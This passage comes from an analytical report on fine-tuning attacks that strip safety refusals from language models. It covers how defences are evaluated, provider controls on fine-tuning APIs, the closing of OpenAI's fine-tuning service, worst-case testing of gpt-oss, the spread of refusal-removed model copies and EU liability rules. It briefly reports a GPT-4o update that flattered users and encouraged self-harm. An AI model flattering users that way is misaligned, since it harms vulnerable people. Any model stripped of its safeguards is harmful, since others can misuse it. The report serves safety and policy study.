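The model could barely do school mathematics because its answers were often nonsense. The second version also gave garbled replies to basic questions, such as what microbiology is. This is worse than over-refusal because the user doesn't get a clear refusal. The last two rows show a particular problem for a safety method: protecting one kind of knowledge had weakened the model's refusals on everything else, probably through catastrophic forgetting.

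The study covers only two defences, but it suggests that other methods may have similar weaknesses. Both defences may still raise an attacker's costs. The study mainly recommends making narrower claims about defences, and compares such claims to the rating of a safe, which can certify that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### How later studies test defences

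Several later studies build this criticism into their methods. Hossain and colleagues searched for each attack's most harmful settings, so that a defence couldn't pass just because the attack's settings happened to be weak. They also used the weights that each defence's inventors had released, so that a failure couldn't be blamed on somebody else applying the defence badly. All five protected models failed against at least one attack.

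Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, address side effects by measuring the model throughout an attack. Every 100 steps they multiply a safety score, the share of weapons-related biology questions the model gets wrong, by its average accuracy on general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the resulting curve:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

A model that becomes useless scores poorly on this measure. TAR came last of 11 models because its capability score was only 0.144, despite a safety score of 0.917 over the attack. A version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training much as Vaccine does, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model from the newer Llama 3.1 series. With only 100 questions per test, that gap is too small to count as a benefit. The measure can't distinguish a model that protects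 its knowledge from one that never had any, which may help explain why a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights came second.

Newer defence papers have also improved their testing, though unevenly. The PATCHER paper used five random seeds, tried attacks that exploit the method's weaknesses, and included results from judges that showed a smaller advantage for the method. Nguyen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of training, but used only LoRA in their main experiments. TAR did worst in the PATCHER comparison, with an attack success rate of 91.2% on one set of requests. However, its training had been cut to match the budget of the other methods, so the result is weak evidence of how TAR performs with full training.

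Even a defence that survived every kind of fine-tuning would not stop other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and doesn't change the weights.

A more modest goal would be to preserve refusals for customers who don't want to remove them. Qi and colleagues suggest that this would still be progress, and it is easier to achieve because these customers aren't looking for settings that break the defence. But recent defence papers mostly test data that contain harmful examples. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics data with no harmful examples, ordinary safety training already kept harmful answers to 2.1%, and Antibody lowered this only to 1.0%. A more useful test would start with ordinary data that do remove refusals, such as the 100 Alpaca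 examples Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and would also measure over-refusal.

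## What providers and regulators do about fine-tuning

No known training method reliably preserves a model's refusals through every kind of fine-tuning, so it matters who can fine-tune a model and who checks the result. A company that offers a fine-tuning API can screen the data, test the fine-tuned model, monitor how people use it and turn customers away. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these controls.

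### Controls on a fine-tuning API

According to its documentation, Microsoft automatically checks training data for harmful content. If the service finds any above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. A filter like this misses data that contain nothing openly harmful. Testing the finished model can reveal damage even when the data looked harmless, and Microsoft also does this before a customer can deploy the model.

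OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the company's own test in more detail. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, advice on illegal acts and sensitive data. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. OpenAI also recommends that customers run their own tests. The minimum dataset is ten examples, the same number that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

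A pass threshold applies to the finished model, so a model can become considerably less safe than the original and still pass. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores vary more between runs after fine-tuning, so a model near the threshold could pass the check once and fail it the next time. The categories also barely cover contextual privacy. Goel and colleagues used OpenAI models whose privacy scores had fallen sharply during fine-tuning, so the checks at the time evidently did not block them.

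*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a more thorough check in which an AI agent examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, then gives the job a risk score. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits on eight kinds of attack that basic content moderation does not catch, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. They report that the agent can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. Five harmless models are too few to show how often the agent would wrongly flag ordinary customers' jobs, which vary far more.

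After deployment, the provider can still monitor requests and answers, because the model runs on its servers. For example, *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks, and that it can shut down accounts. Such monitoring can catch openly dangerous requests even when fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. It is less likely to detect an assistant putting an unnecessary medical detail in an ordinary work email.

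Providers can also limit who gets access. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers only (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Google and Amazon were still offering business customers fine-tuning of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in May, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). In 2025, Murphy and colleagues had removed refusals from older Gemini and Claude models by fine-tuning them, despite the controls on those models.

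### The closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It began to close the service in May 2026. The dates below come from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
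| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose the ability to train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including fine-tuned versions |

A fine-tuned model works until OpenAI retires the model it was built from. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will be able to use the result for only nine days.

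In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, OpenAI explained the decision by saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the quoted passages, so they aren't evidence that the closure was a response to research on lost refusals.

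Some customers will miss the service. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one developer wrote that the change hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, agrees with the company that fine-tuning works but says it is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

### What the closure means for research

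Much of the evidence on closed models came from this service, including the ten-example experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Enron study and the tests of contextual privacy. The closure makes those results harder to check. Once OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, outside researchers can't use its service to test whether a model recalled the Enron addresses or guessed them, though the original team could still examine any answers it saved.

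Researchers with active accounts can still repeat the training used in studies of GPT-4.1 until early January. According to Sawers, OpenAI has said that it won't add new models to the service while it winds down, so outside researchers can't use it to test whether ten examples would remove refusals from GPT-6. Future work will depend even more on open-weight models, and it may be hard to tell how far its results apply to the leading closed models.

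The closure also weakens an argument from early 2024. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that closed models with a fine-tuning API were much closer in risk to open models than policy debates assumed. That was a fair conclusion from the 2023 experiments, but it doesn't apply to a closed model that customers can't fine-tune.

### Why these controls don't bind open-weight models

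Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters supplied with it, and the developer can't take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month.

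The developer can therefore best reduce the risk before release. It can filter the pre-training data or try to make the model resist tampering. However, Casper and colleagues report that safeguards added after pre-training have been confirmed by outside testers to resist at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The developer can also release the model in stages, for example by offering a fine-tuning API first and seeing what people do with it. It would then have a reason to leave the data users submit for fine-tuning largely unrestricted, so that it could observe the misuse a full release would allow while it can still change its plans.

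Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The reports for six families mentioned curating data for safety, at least briefly. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages, and only the reports on gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tampered with the model. Developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, as the researchers point out, but outsiders can't assess those precautions.

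### Testing the worst case before release

In its study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker fine-tuned it. The hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build such a model from scratch. The researchers first removed the model's refusals, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

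They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss, which could search the web, scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had web access.

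The training had little effect on hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had not refused these tasks, and most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

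OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released gpt-oss.

Testing gpt-oss after hostile training is a much better basis for a decision than counting the original model's refusals, because a user can remove those refusals. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the study may have underestimated the risk in other ways, because its training datasets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and most of its tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. People may also find better methods after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the model. The study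 covered only biology and hacking, so it doesn't show whether hostile training would make gpt-oss more useful for fraud or reveal personal data.

Comparing a new model with what is already available measures its marginal risk, the danger that its release adds. If every developer relies on this comparison, each release can be slightly more capable than the last and still look acceptable, even though the total increase is large. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They warn that even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

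OpenAI used its own advanced training methods, which most developers don't have. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software, a cheaper alternative. It includes harmless fine-tuning, openly hostile training and attacks in several languages. Developers could use it to check whether refusals survive, but they would still need separate tests of what the altered model can do.

### Shared models without refusals

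Most people who want an open-weight model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one, because others have already published altered copies. In May 2026, NPR counted more than 6,000 copies on the hosting site Hugging Face whose weights had been edited directly to suppress refusals, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Michigan Public, 2026). These outnumber the copies made by other methods, including fine-tuning, so preventing harmful fine-tuning would leave most altered copies unaffected.

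The count shows that removing refusals has become easy and popular, but it doesn't show how many people use the altered models or what they use them for. One original model can have many altered copies, and some may have hardly any users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 model repositories on the same site, also found that the number of such models is growing. Gizmodo reported that at least one company now sells a recent open-weight model with many of its safeguards removed.

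Evidence of harm from altered text models is mostly anecdotal, partly because people run the models on their own computers. An organisation cited by NPR says a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used such a model to research an attack on a building. The evidence is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Models without refusals also have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks.

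Hosting sites can restrict models trained for harmful purposes, but they struggle to find them all among thousands of models. They also can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who answers for a modified model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody else fine-tunes the model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under European Commission guidelines meant to fill this gap, a person or company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

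Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. Olmo 3's developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training. If each token takes about the same amount of computing in fine-tuning, crossing the threshold for that model would take nearly two trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 25,000 tokens, about 80 million times fewer.

The threshold lets most developers adapt models without heavy paperwork, as the Commission wants. But it is a poor measure of changes in safety, because removing refusals takes very little computing. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, says that regulators should assess significant change case by case, with the one-third test as a general presumption, so a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk might in principle count. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people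 who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it specifically mentions the computing threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The new provider has to document the changes and the new training data. The original provider may remain responsible for its own model. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a company that fine-tunes a model on patient letters still has to follow data protection law, however little computing it uses.

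Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models against attacks and report serious incidents. According to the FAQ, the Commission will enforce model providers' duties from 2 August 2026, including with fines, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The FAQ doesn't specify whether the tests must include hostile fine-tuning. If they don't have to, a developer could test only the version it releases and miss the harmful behavior a user could add by fine-tuning it.

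### Whether to restrict fine-tuning

The case for restrictions rests on how easily fine-tuning removes refusals and how much a capable model could then do. In University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026), Sirisha Rambhatla, who helped run the tests of 21 open-weight models, says such a model could cause harm on a scale no person could manage by hand. The tests show that the safeguards fail, but they don't measure real-world harm.

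The dispute over open models intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3, a model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach to open models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more of them, according to *Media Monitor*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run all kinds of models.

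One objection is that restrictions would slow safety research. Independent researchers made most of the known findings about how fine-tuning removes refusals, and they needed models they could retrain and whose internals they could examine. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study a model nearly as capable as the leading ones. Developers could give approved researchers access to closed models, but the developers would then choose who tests their claims.

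Businesses also have ordinary reasons to fine-tune, such as producing a particular format or handling specialised vocabulary. Better prompts may now meet many of these needs, as OpenAI says. Customers who still need fine-tuning could move to another provider or train an open-weight model. If they choose an open model, nobody else will screen their data or test the result, so closing an API could leave some well-meaning customers with fewer protections.

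Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. The developer of one tool for removing refusals similarly objected to NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable. But a company can run and adapt an open model without removing its refusals, so the benefits of competition don't require every safeguard to be removable. However, no developer has yet found a way to publish weights that people can adapt freely but can't make harmful.

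The effect of restricting fine-tuning depends on which models people can already download. Open models trail the leading closed models by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*. Limiting the fine-tuning of an older closed model therefore does little to stop a determined attacker who can retrain an open model of similar ability. Publishing a model that is clearly more capable than existing open ones has larger consequences, so a requirement to test the worst case before release would be most useful there.
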